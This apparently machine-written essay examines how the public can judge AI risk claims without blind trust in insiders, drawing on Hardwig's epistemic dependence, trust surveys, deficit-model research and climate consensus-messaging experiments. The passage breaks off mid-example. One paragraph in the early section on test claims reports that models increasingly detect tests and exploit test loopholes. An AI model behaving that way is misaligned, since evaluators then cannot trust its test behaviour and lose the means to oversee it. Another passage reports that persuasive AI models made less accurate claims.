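# Communicating AI risk to the public without asking for blind trust in insiders

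## Why can most people not judge AI risk claims for themselves?

"AI risk" is a loose name for the harms that artificial intelligence causes now or might cause later, from telephone scams that use cloned voices to human extinction. Most of the current debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT or Claude that can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable of these systems.

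Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) surveyed the evidence on AI risks in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They found that some risks already cause documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. Governments face what they call an "evidence dilemma", because capabilities grow quickly and evidence about risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting may leave people exposed.

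Governments have advisers, but a member of the public usually has only a headline. The person quoted in it is often an insider, meaning someone, including former staff, whose claim about AI draws on work, access or income at an organisation that develops it. The warnings of September 2026 came from insiders. Insiders may know more about the systems than anyone else, but they may also have more to gain or lose from what the public believes. How well a listener can judge an insider's claim despite this depends on what kind of claim it is.

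### Four kinds of claim

Some claims concern harms already on record. Criminals use AI to make material for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of people without their consent. A lay person can recognize that a fraud took place without understanding how a model works, because the evidence can include a victim's account, a court judgment and sometimes the fake itself. It is harder to know how common such frauds are, and Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic data on prevalence and severity. The cause of a particular harm can also be hard to establish. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that AI companies have over anyone who asks them for evidence, including control of the model, its training data, the internal documents and the logs of what the system did after release. A family that blames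 a chatbot for an injury may have the whole conversation and still not know what the company knew or how the system treats other users.

Other claims concern tests in which researchers put a model in an artificial situation and report what it did. Bengio and colleagues, for example, report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. A lay person can read the published account and, if the model is on sale, try a similar prompt. This check is weaker than it looks, because a model's answers vary from run to run, companies replace versions, and the researchers may have used a model that nobody outside can reach. Readers also may not know how many scenarios the researchers tried before the striking one. Models' ability to detect tests is a problem for the researchers too, because good behaviour during a detected test is little evidence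 of how a model behaves otherwise.

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In the original chart, the horizon of leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the work with evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that exponential growth continued for some abilities. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. They designed evaluations for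 METR staff, who considered none of them useful.

Anyone can look at the chart, and anyone who has used these models for a year has some feel for the change, but the chart is hard to read correctly. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace a worker for two hours, because the success rate is only 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm.

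A skilled outsider can check more than most people can. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. AI wrote practically all of the code for this check, so lack of technical skill may be a smaller obstacle than it was, but lack of data is still an obstacle. If METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

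Forecasts of catastrophe concern the AI risks that are hardest for anyone to observe. Many are about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. Mowshowitz wrote that if it came as fast as a simple reading of the trend suggests, one would expect it to go poorly and be "likely to cause everyone to die". He added that the estimates could be wrong, that the companies could stop, and that perhaps it would go well.

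The forecast relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had far more access than the public gets. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So publishing everything would not settle the matter. The step from "AI is speeding up research at one company" to "everyone dies" also depends on arguments about events that have not happened and so cannot be checked in Anthropic's records.

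Speakers often present different AI risk claims together, starting with a documented fraud and ending with extinction, but the good evidence for the fraud does not support the claim about extinction.

### Specialists depend on testimony too

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that nobody, scientists included, can always follow the advice to learn enough to check claims for themselves.

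Hardwig's argument concerns two people. A has investigated a claim and has evidence for it. B has not investigated it, lacks the training to do so, and cannot weigh A's evidence or perhaps even understand it, but has good reasons to think that A carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig held that B can then rationally believe the claim. B's reasons are unusual because they concern A's competence and add nothing to the case for the claim itself, so a chain of such reasons must end with someone who has the actual evidence. One could object that a competent witness's word is itself evidence. Hardwig disagreed, but thought that most of the argument would stand if one accepts that B's reasons depend on A's.

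A person could perhaps study one subject well enough to judge its claims. In Hardwig's view, someone who tried to do this for every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs, and so with less rational ones. Physicists do not try to work everything out for themselves either. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then split into five geographic groups to analyse it. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made any revisions to theory that the result might require.

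Asking someone else whom to trust does not end the dependence either. A patient who asks the family doctor to name a good cardiologist now relies on the family doctor's judgment too. Similarly, a reader of the Mowshowitz forecast relies on Mowshowitz, who relies on METR, which relied in part on what Anthropic showed it.

Hardwig went on to conclude that where expert opinion exists, a rational lay person ordinarily ought not to make up their own mind. Many readers will find this too strong, but he allowed exceptions, and several apply to claims about AI. A lay person may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to lay people than to fellow specialists, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. Hardwig also conceded that when the best experts disagree, a lay person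 has no method for deciding and should suspend belief if possible. Finally, he assumed that sustained inquiry helps to answer the question at hand. It plainly does for heart disease, but it is far less clear whether years of study make anyone much better at foreseeing an unprecedented catastrophe.

Despite the exceptions, everyone has to rely on other people's testimony, so the choice is between better and worse reasons for relying on it.

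### What makes deference reasonable

Deference means believing a claim because someone better placed to know says it, without assessing the evidence oneself. It is blind when the believer has no independent reason to think the source competent, honest and open to correction. Trust is warranted when it is based on evidence that the source is trustworthy on the matter in question, since a brilliant programmer may be a poor guide to biological weapons. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, distinguish trusting, which the audience does, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the communicator, and note that people can trust an untrustworthy communicator or distrust a trustworthy one.

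A claim is checkable if a non-specialist can run a test that could count against it, or see the result of such a test. METR's doubling time is partly checkable in this sense. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis could have shown that the trend didn't hold, and anyone can read that it did hold.

A patient whose surgeon recommends a heart operation cannot interpret the scan, but does not have to trust the surgeon blindly. The surgeon has done the operation before, and the hospital knows how those patients fared. A licensing body examined the surgeon and can take the licence away. If the surgeon is negligent, the patient can sue. A second cardiologist can look at the same scan and disagree. None of these checks require the patient to understand cardiology, and together they make it hard for a bad surgeon to keep practising unnoticed.

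People who forecast an AI catastrophe lack, most obviously, a track record. AI has never caused an extinction, and if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to credit the forecaster. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that software engineering predictions published on 14 January 2026 felt "much too conservative" only a month later. Publishing a miss like that helps readers judge a forecaster, but it tells them rather little about extinction, because someone who is good at predicting what models can do may not be good at predicting what will happen to people as a result.

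No body licenses AI forecasters or disqualifies them for carelessness. A doctorate in machine learning is evidence that its holder can build or study models, which is only part of what a forecast about society requires. Liability is weak even for recorded harms, because the companies hold so much of the evidence, and it hardly applies to forecasts. Someone who wrongly predicts disaster or safety usually loses some reputation at most.

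Second opinions on tests and trends can be quite good, within the limits of access. METR's position at Anthropic was rather like that of a second cardiologist who sees the whole scan but is allowed to show the patient only part of it. A second opinion helps less with forecasts of the catastrophe itself, because both forecasters lack the same data.

### What people look for in a scientist

When people cannot judge a claim, they judge the person making it. *'Follow the science'* explains that researchers commonly sort the qualities people look for into competence (does the scientist know the subject?), integrity (is the scientist honest?) and benevolence (does the scientist care about people's well-being?). Some researchers add openness (does the scientist listen to feedback?).

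Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, asked 71,922 people to rate scientists on four qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5. Scientists scored 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for benevolence and 3.33 for openness. About 57% of respondents thought most scientists are honest, and 42% thought scientists pay attention to others' views. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* found that perceived competence mattered about equally across fields, while perceived morality was more strongly linked to trust in publicly contentious fields.

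AI is such a field, and its scientists rate poorly on trustworthiness. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked US adults similar questions, though on a different scale. In 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence and scientists in general scored 3.91, a modest gap. The gap was larger for trustworthiness, at 2.97 against 3.56. In 2024, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists' credibility slips*, 28% of respondents agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, compared with 59% for scientists in general.

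These perceptions may be unfair. Respondents may have pictured the people who build AI, in which case the figures are weaker evidence of how they see academics who criticise it. Still, a speaker who responds to distrust by listing qualifications addresses the smaller of the two doubts.

### Persuading people and helping them judge

A person who communicates about AI risk may want to persuade the audience to accept a conclusion, or to help the audience weigh the evidence and reach its own. Alexandra Freeman, one of Kerr's co-authors, told a World Health Organization webinar that science communicators must first decide whether to persuade or inform, according to AIHA's *Frequencies and Fact Boxes*.

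Persuading people often conflicts with informing them. Kerr and colleagues point out that a message built to persuade as strongly as possible will play down or leave out contrary evidence and uncertainty. In one of their experiments, UK participants read either a persuasive text about nuclear power or a balanced one that set out risks, benefits and the quality of the evidence. Readers of the persuasive text expressed significantly stronger support for nuclear power but rated the information as less trustworthy.

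Whether the persuasive text "worked" therefore depends on what its writer was trying to achieve, and the same is true of messages about AI. Measuring only how worried readers become doesn't show whether a message informed them or pushed them. To find out whether it helps people judge claims, a researcher would have to show them both weak and strong claims and see whether they can tell the difference.

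## Does giving people more facts change their minds?

When the public disagrees with scientists, a common response is to explain the science better. This assumes that people resist scientific claims mainly because they lack scientific knowledge. Researchers call this assumption the deficit model, and most of them use the term as a criticism.

Histories of the idea often start with *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), a report by the geneticist Walter Bodmer and a working group for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Bodmer's group argued that better public understanding would make the country more prosperous and improve public and private decisions, and told scientists they had a duty to communicate. A more immediate worry was that major cuts in research funding had become a real prospect as the public grew more suspicious of science, according to *Science knowledge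 and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008).

Sociologists soon objected. Brian Wynne, who studied Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident, argued that lay people may know relevant things that the scientists advising them do not.

Both sides of the argument about AI can hold a version of the deficit model, expecting knowledge to bring the public round to their own view. A developer may think people fear AI because they do not understand it, which is the original version of the model. A campaigner may think people would be far more frightened if they did understand it, which is how many scientists have thought about climate change.

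The model combines three claims: that the public knows little science, that this ignorance causes the opposition, and that teaching people would reduce that opposition. Critics and defenders often argue about all three at once, although the evidence for each is quite different.

### How much the public knows

The claim about ignorance has the best support, at least if knowledge means what people learn from textbooks. In 1988 the American researcher Jon Miller and a British group that included John Durant developed a quiz that many surveys have used since. It asks, for example, whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues report in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (2024) that large majorities in early American and European surveys could not recognise basic facts of this kind. Scores are still modest. In *Science beliefs, political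 ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans 12 basic questions. The averages were 7.3 and 6.6 correct answers, some of them probably lucky guesses.

A quiz like this misses a lot of what people know. A call-centre worker may think antibiotics kill viruses and still know better than most scientists how her employer's chatbot fails.

### Whether people oppose what they do not understand

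If ignorance causes opposition, people who know more science should think better of it. Allum and colleagues tested this with 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, conducted between 1989 and 2004. They reanalysed the raw data instead of pooling published results, partly because journals tend to favour significant findings. For each survey, they estimated how well people's quiz scores predicted their attitudes to science, after allowing for age, sex and education. Many surveys asked about several topics, so there were 499 estimates in all.

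The average was 0.08. If two people are the same age and sex and have the same education, but one scores a standard deviation higher on the quiz (roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth), the higher scorer would typically be 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science. Knowledge by itself therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. The link is tiny, but it doesn't seem to be an accident. When Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of zero, to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average fell only to 0.05.

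The link between knowledge and attitudes varied by topic. General knowledge had a link of 0.14 with attitudes to science as a whole, but practically none with attitudes to genetically modified (GM) food. Knowledge of biology and genetics was more strongly linked to attitudes to GM food, although the model's coefficients still imply a link of only about 0.07. People with more general knowledge were slightly less favourable to environmental science. The questions may explain this, since one asked whether modern science will solve environmental problems with little change to our way of life, and a well-informed person may have good reasons to say no.

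Sturgis and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries. They found a similar link (0.158), which was positive in every country except Morocco. They acknowledge that their measure of knowledge was poor, as it had three questions, one of which was whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine.

People who know more science like it a little more almost everywhere, but that doesn't show that knowledge is the reason. People who enjoy science are likely to learn more of it, and a good teacher may produce both the knowledge and the enthusiasm. Allum and colleagues deliberately avoided causal explanations.

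### When the better informed disagree more

Climate change is a closer comparison for AI risk than GM food, because climate scientists want the public to worry more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their science knowledge and their ability to use numbers (numeracy). People with higher scores were very slightly less worried. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy. If people underrated climate change because they could not follow the science, those with higher scores should have been more worried.

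Values made a far bigger difference. People who favoured social hierarchy and disliked collective interference rated the risk 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it 7.4. Greater knowledge and numeracy went with slightly more worry among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap was widest among the best informed. The pattern was the same for nuclear power.

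Kahan and colleagues suggested that this is sensible behaviour for an individual, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can greatly affect their friendships. They gave the example of an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City whose colleagues might shun anyone who seemed anxious about global warming. That worker has a motive to find fault with the evidence, and a scientific education makes that easier to do. They described this interpretation as provisional and called for experiments to test it.

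Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern in answers from 2006 and 2010 to the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Political or religious divisions over stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change were wider among people with more education or science knowledge, but divisions over nanotechnology and GM food were not. The climate result is shaky because it comes from 141 respondents.

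Clever rationalising is only one possible explanation. Drummond and Fischhoff point out that education may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge, which would push them towards more extreme positions. Educated people may also be more aware of which side their party or church has taken. The survey could not distinguish between these explanations, but on all six topics, people with more confidence in the scientific community were more likely to accept its findings.

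Education does not appear to drive people apart in general. Pennycook and colleagues asked two samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 contentious topics, including vaccines, nuclear power and homeopathy. Basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of agreement with the scientific position. They also checked whether better reasoners among Democrats and Republicans leaned in opposite directions, as Kahan's theory predicts. In one sample this did not happen on any topic. In the other it happened on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang. Across all topics, with each party in each sample counted separately, better reasoning was associated with agreeing with the scientific position in 40 of 68 cases and with disagreeing in six.

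Nearly half of the larger sample failed an attention check. Pennycook and colleagues had planned to exclude these people but kept them in, though they report that the correlations were very similar either way. Politics also remained a better predictor than knowledge on the group of topics where liberals tend to hold the scientific view, which included global warming. So Kahan's pattern is probably real, but it seems to occur on a few topics that have become tied to political or religious identity.

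### Why these correlations cannot show that information is useless

All of these surveys compare people who already differ in what they know. Such comparisons are poor evidence for or against the claim that teaching reduces opposition, because that claim is about what happens when someone learns something new.

Polarisation by knowledge is compatible with information having a large effect, a small one or none. Suppose everyone in Kahan's sample read an article about climate change and rated the risk one point higher because of it. The two groups would be just as far apart as before, and the correlations between knowledge and concern would be the same (ignoring people who were already at the top of the scale).

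These surveys also mostly test knowledge that has little bearing on the risk in question. Learning that electrons are smaller than atoms, for example, gives a person no reason to worry more about rising seas. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to ask people how a neural network is trained, find that their answers barely predict their views on extinction, and conclude that there is no point in telling them what safety tests have found.

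Kahan nevertheless said in *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), a press release from his university, that "more information can help solve the climate change conflict." His condition was that no group should feel that accepting a piece of evidence means betraying its own side.

### What happens when people get the information

Researchers can test what information does by giving it to some people at random and comparing them with people who did not get it. In the most famous study of this kind, *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe the weapons had existed. This became known as the backfire effect, and it seemed to imply that correcting people on a sensitive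 subject could be worse than saying nothing.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested 52 issues on which a backfire seemed possible. None of their corrections produced one. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side.

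Some people may move in the opposite direction from the average. *Contested science* describes an experiment in which 11.9% of participants who saw evidence about climate change ended with a more extreme version of their initial belief. For nanotechnology, the figure was 8.8%. These minorities are large enough to matter, but a communicator who withheld evidence because of them would also be withholding it from everyone else.

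Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, tested both how people expect climate news to affect readers and how it actually affects them. They narrowed 3.6 million articles down to 60 that survey respondents thought most likely to persuade climate sceptics. People who supported climate action predicted that even these articles would not change sceptical readers' minds. Sceptics predicted that the articles would make other sceptics about half a standard deviation more hostile.

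The researchers then recruited 1,000 American sceptics and analysed the answers of 935. Two-thirds of the sceptics read one of the climate articles, and the rest read about an unrelated subject such as space exploration. The climate articles strengthened belief in the seriousness of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations, and the predicted backfire did not appear. For comparison, Tohidi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect across 76 experiments on climate attitudes was only 0.08.

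Some of the articles used moral arguments or personal stories as well as statistics, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from facts. Readers answered the questions right after reading, and the change may have faded later. The articles also did not change average support for climate policies, intentions to act or donations from participants' bonus payments. People may accept that a problem is serious and still dislike the proposed solution, or think that their own contribution would make no difference. Informing the public about AI risk would probably leave a similar gap between concern and demand for regulation.

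A conversation can address a reader's particular reasons for doubt in a way that one short article cannot. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Conspiracy believers are thought to be among the hardest people to persuade with facts, so this is strong evidence that facts can change minds.

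The chatbot's patience and politeness could still have been what persuaded people. The same researchers tested this in *Just the facts* (2025) by varying the model's instructions. The conversations lost most of their persuasive effect when the model had to argue without facts and evidence, which suggests that the content accounted for much of that effect.

Claims do not have to be true to persuade people in this way. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. Most participants had no practical way to check so many specific claims in quick succession. Someone persuaded by claims they cannot check may be deferring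 to the speaker as much as someone who accepts a bare assertion. In the conspiracy experiment, the model's claims were mostly accurate, but participants had to take this largely on trust.

### Which information, and to what end

Some communication researchers now think the rejection of the deficit model has gone too far. Besley and Yeo (2026), in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is*, argue that the evidence shows only a weak relationship between one type of textbook knowledge and favourable attitudes to science, not that informing people is pointless. They see substantial evidence that communication can change beliefs and feelings when it covers risks and benefits, what other people do and approve of, what the audience can do, or whether the source is trustworthy. This includes well-designed one-way communication, such as an article or a leaflet, which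 critics of the deficit model often treat as obsolete.

The argument fits the experiments rather well, at least on beliefs. Besley and Yeo add that changes in beliefs and feelings often go together with changes in behaviour, but the climate experiment is less encouraging on this point. They also use "information" broadly, to include statements such as "most climate scientists agree". That statement shows people whom to believe without teaching them any physics. It may do so very effectively and still leave them no better at judging the claim.

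The usual alternative to one-way communication is dialogue. A House of Lords committee recommended more of it in 2000, and many scientific bodies have since held public meetings and consultations. But a scientist can listen patiently at such a meeting and still consider it a failure if the audience leaves unconvinced, because the aim is still to persuade. The conspiracy chatbot is an extreme example. It responded to each person's own reasons, but it had instructions to change the person's mind and could not have come away with a different view itself.

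That may be acceptable when the question is whether the Moon landings took place, but it is much less so when the disagreement is partly about values. Someone who opposes GM crops may accept that they are safe to eat but object to the kind of farming they encourage. Two people may likewise agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe but disagree about whether faster medical research is worth that risk. More facts about AI will not settle their disagreement, because it doesn't come from a lack of knowledge.

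The critics were right that scientific ignorance explains little of the opposition to science, that general scientific education does little to change views on a particular dispute, and that disagreement is not always a mistake for experts to correct. But specific, relevant evidence does change beliefs, usually by a modest amount and sometimes among people who seem unlikely to listen, so the popular version of their critique, that facts don't change minds, is false.

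So for AI risk, explaining how neural networks work is probably less useful than reporting what a particular test found, who ran it and what result would have counted against the claim. Timing may also matter. Drummond and Fischhoff found no extra polarisation among more educated people on nanotechnology and GM food, which were controversial but had not become part of the wider political and religious conflict in America. If worrying about AI becomes a mark of belonging to one party, new evidence may still move people on both sides, but they will have a social reason to resist even good evidence.

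## What has climate communication shown about saying that experts agree?

A consensus message states how many relevant experts agree on a claim. In the most studied example, people read that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. Such a message relies on people deferring to experts, so how many people it persuades is a separate question from whether it gives them a good reason to change their minds.

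### The gateway belief model

Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed that telling people about the consensus first raises their estimate of how many scientists agree. In this model, the higher estimate makes them more confident that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. These changes then increase their support for action. Perceived agreement is the "gateway" because telling people about the consensus affects their other beliefs, worry and support for action only through this estimate.

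To test the model, they showed Americans one of ten versions of the 97% message, including plain text, a pie chart and metaphors. A control group read unrelated news. All 1,104 participants answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group.

The effect shrank at every later step. Each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.15 points more belief that humans are the cause, and each extra point of worry went with 0.19 points more support for action. Multiplying the published figures along the chain turns the 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement into about half a point more support for action. So even if the model is right in every detail, one message is unlikely to do much for policy.

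Dan Kahan, who led the study of science literacy and polarisation, thought the data did not support the model at all. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), he pointed out that the published analysis used the comparison with the control group only for the first step and relied on correlations for the later ones. People who raised their estimate of agreement also tended to become more worried, but that could have other causes, such as some people giving more agreeable answers the second time they see a question. When Kahan compared the two groups directly, people who had seen the message scored 1.3 points higher than the control group on belief in climate change and 2.5 points higher on support for action, but neither difference was statistically significant.

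Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Edward Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that Kahan should have compared how much each person's answers changed, which is a more sensitive test than comparing final scores. On that test, the message significantly increased worry and the belief that humans are causing climate change, but not the belief that climate change is happening. They also noted that the control group had only 115 people, while 989 saw a message. Their replication, with 6,301 participants split evenly between the two groups, found effects on every outcome, including support for action.

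The replication is good evidence that the message changes more than people's estimate of the consensus, but it doesn't show that the changes happen in the order the model proposes. A sentence about what 97% of scientists have concluded also states the conclusion, so it may affect belief in climate change directly. Experiments that test the model in reverse, using misinformation, have the same problem. In one with 755 participants, according to PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, misinformation lowered both perceived consensus and belief in human-caused climate change, but the drop in perceived consensus might not have caused the drop in belief.

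A simpler worry about the first step is that some people may only be repeating the number they just read. Kahan found that nearly a third of those who saw the message then gave 97% as their estimate. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that the message still corrects misperceptions even if every answer at or near 97% was repetition. People who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than the others, which would be unexpected if they were only remembering a number. But this second finding is weaker than the first, because it could also be explained by some participants trying to please the researchers.

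### What happened in 27 countries

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States. Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tried the message on 10,527 people on six continents. They reported the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers compare effects on questions with different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0 means that the average person who saw the message is in the middle of the control group, and a d of 0.47 means that person is above roughly 68% of it.

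| Outcome | d | Share of the control group below the average person who saw the message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

Researchers usually call an effect of 0.47 moderate. The effects on belief and worry are very small, and Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence that the message had no direct effect on support for action. Earlier meta-analyses had found much the same pattern, in which people readily accept that scientists agree but change their own views of the climate only slightly as a result.

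The participants were mostly urban and 68% had a degree. Before seeing any message, they put scientific agreement at 85% on average, so many had little left to learn. The effects might be larger in a less informed population. People on the political right and people with less trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others, mainly because their estimates were less accurate to begin with. Among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left tended to correct theirs more.

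A third group also read that 88% of surveyed climate experts regard climate change as a crisis. This made people more confident in their estimates of agreement but did not add to their worry or support for action. Participants had already put this agreement at 84%, so they learned little from the figure. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, since even a little visible dissent can weaken a consensus message. Communicators who want to persuade therefore have a motive to choose the claim with the highest agreement, even if it is not the one the public most needs to know.

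### How consensus messages compare with other messages

A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many messages at once, using the same control group and outcome measures for all of them. This makes the messages easier to compare than if separate teams had tested each one on different people.

Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted the plan before the results were known, so it could not reject the study for disappointing results. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly, even to messages that theory predicted would suit one side better.

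*How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that consensus messages had the strongest effect on belief that the world has warmed over the past century, though only by a few points. Voelkel compared the messages to physical therapy, which has to be repeated, rather than to surgery. Repetition may help less than this comparison suggests, because people who have already heard a consensus message respond less to it. In an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov, which Kahan cites, consensus information immediately made people more likely to accept human causation, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

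The news articles that Tohidi and colleagues tested likewise changed beliefs but not donations. Such results count against campaigners' promises that better messages will produce action, but they don't show that people failed to understand or accept the evidence.

### What doom-laden messages did

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) was a larger megastudy that tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One kind presented facts about the effects of climate change in the gloomy style of much news coverage, to provoke negative emotions. The researchers measured belief, support for policies, willingness to share a climate fact on social media, and effort. To measure effort, they let participants check up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and paid for a real tree for each completed page.

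Of the 11 messages, the gloomy one raised people's willingness to share the most, by 12.1% compared with the control group, but it also appeared to reduce the number of trees they planted. The message that made climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points out of 100. Having people write a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. No message increased tree planting in the main analysis.

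Some of the researchers wrote in an essay for Resilience that the study suggests "very serious downsides to doomerism". The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The messages that reduced tree planting included the letter to the future and an appeal to work together, neither of which is especially gloomy. They were also the messages that took longest to complete, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent on each message, some of the negative effects remained, but five messages, including the one about scientific consensus, seemed to increase planting. They had not planned this analysis in advance and recommended testing the result on behaviour that takes no time, such as donating.

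The evidence is stronger for the contrast between sharing and the other outcomes. Judged only by how far it spread online, the gloomy message was the best choice, but other messages did more to increase belief and policy support. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 further messages on 31,324 Americans to see which would lead people to campaign. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive ones did.

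The consensus message raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). With 11 messages, 63 countries and four outcomes, chance alone will produce some large differences in both directions, so the Canadian result is a poor reason to avoid telling Canadians about the consensus. Većkalov and colleagues, whose sample included 399 Canadians, found evidence that the effect on support for action does not vary between countries.

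### What agreement tells people about the experts

These studies differ on who responds to a consensus message. Većkalov and colleagues found larger corrections on the political right, while Voelkel and colleagues found little difference between parties. A later analysis of the 63-country data found that the message worked on liberals but not on other groups. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that depends less on politics. When people hear that nearly all scientists in a field agree, they learn about both the climate and the scientists.

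Scientists may agree because they are skilled and have all found the right answer, or because they are biased, which Orchinik and colleagues define as expressing a view regardless of the evidence. A listener who is unsure what climate scientists are like has to judge which explanation is more likely to decide how much weight to give their agreement.

The reasoning is easier to follow with numbers. The ones below are invented for illustration and do not come from the experiment.

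Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that there is a 50% chance the experts are herding, meaning that they follow one another, rather than honest. Honest experts will agree on the claim with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Herding experts will agree on it with a probability of 0.9 whether it is true or not.

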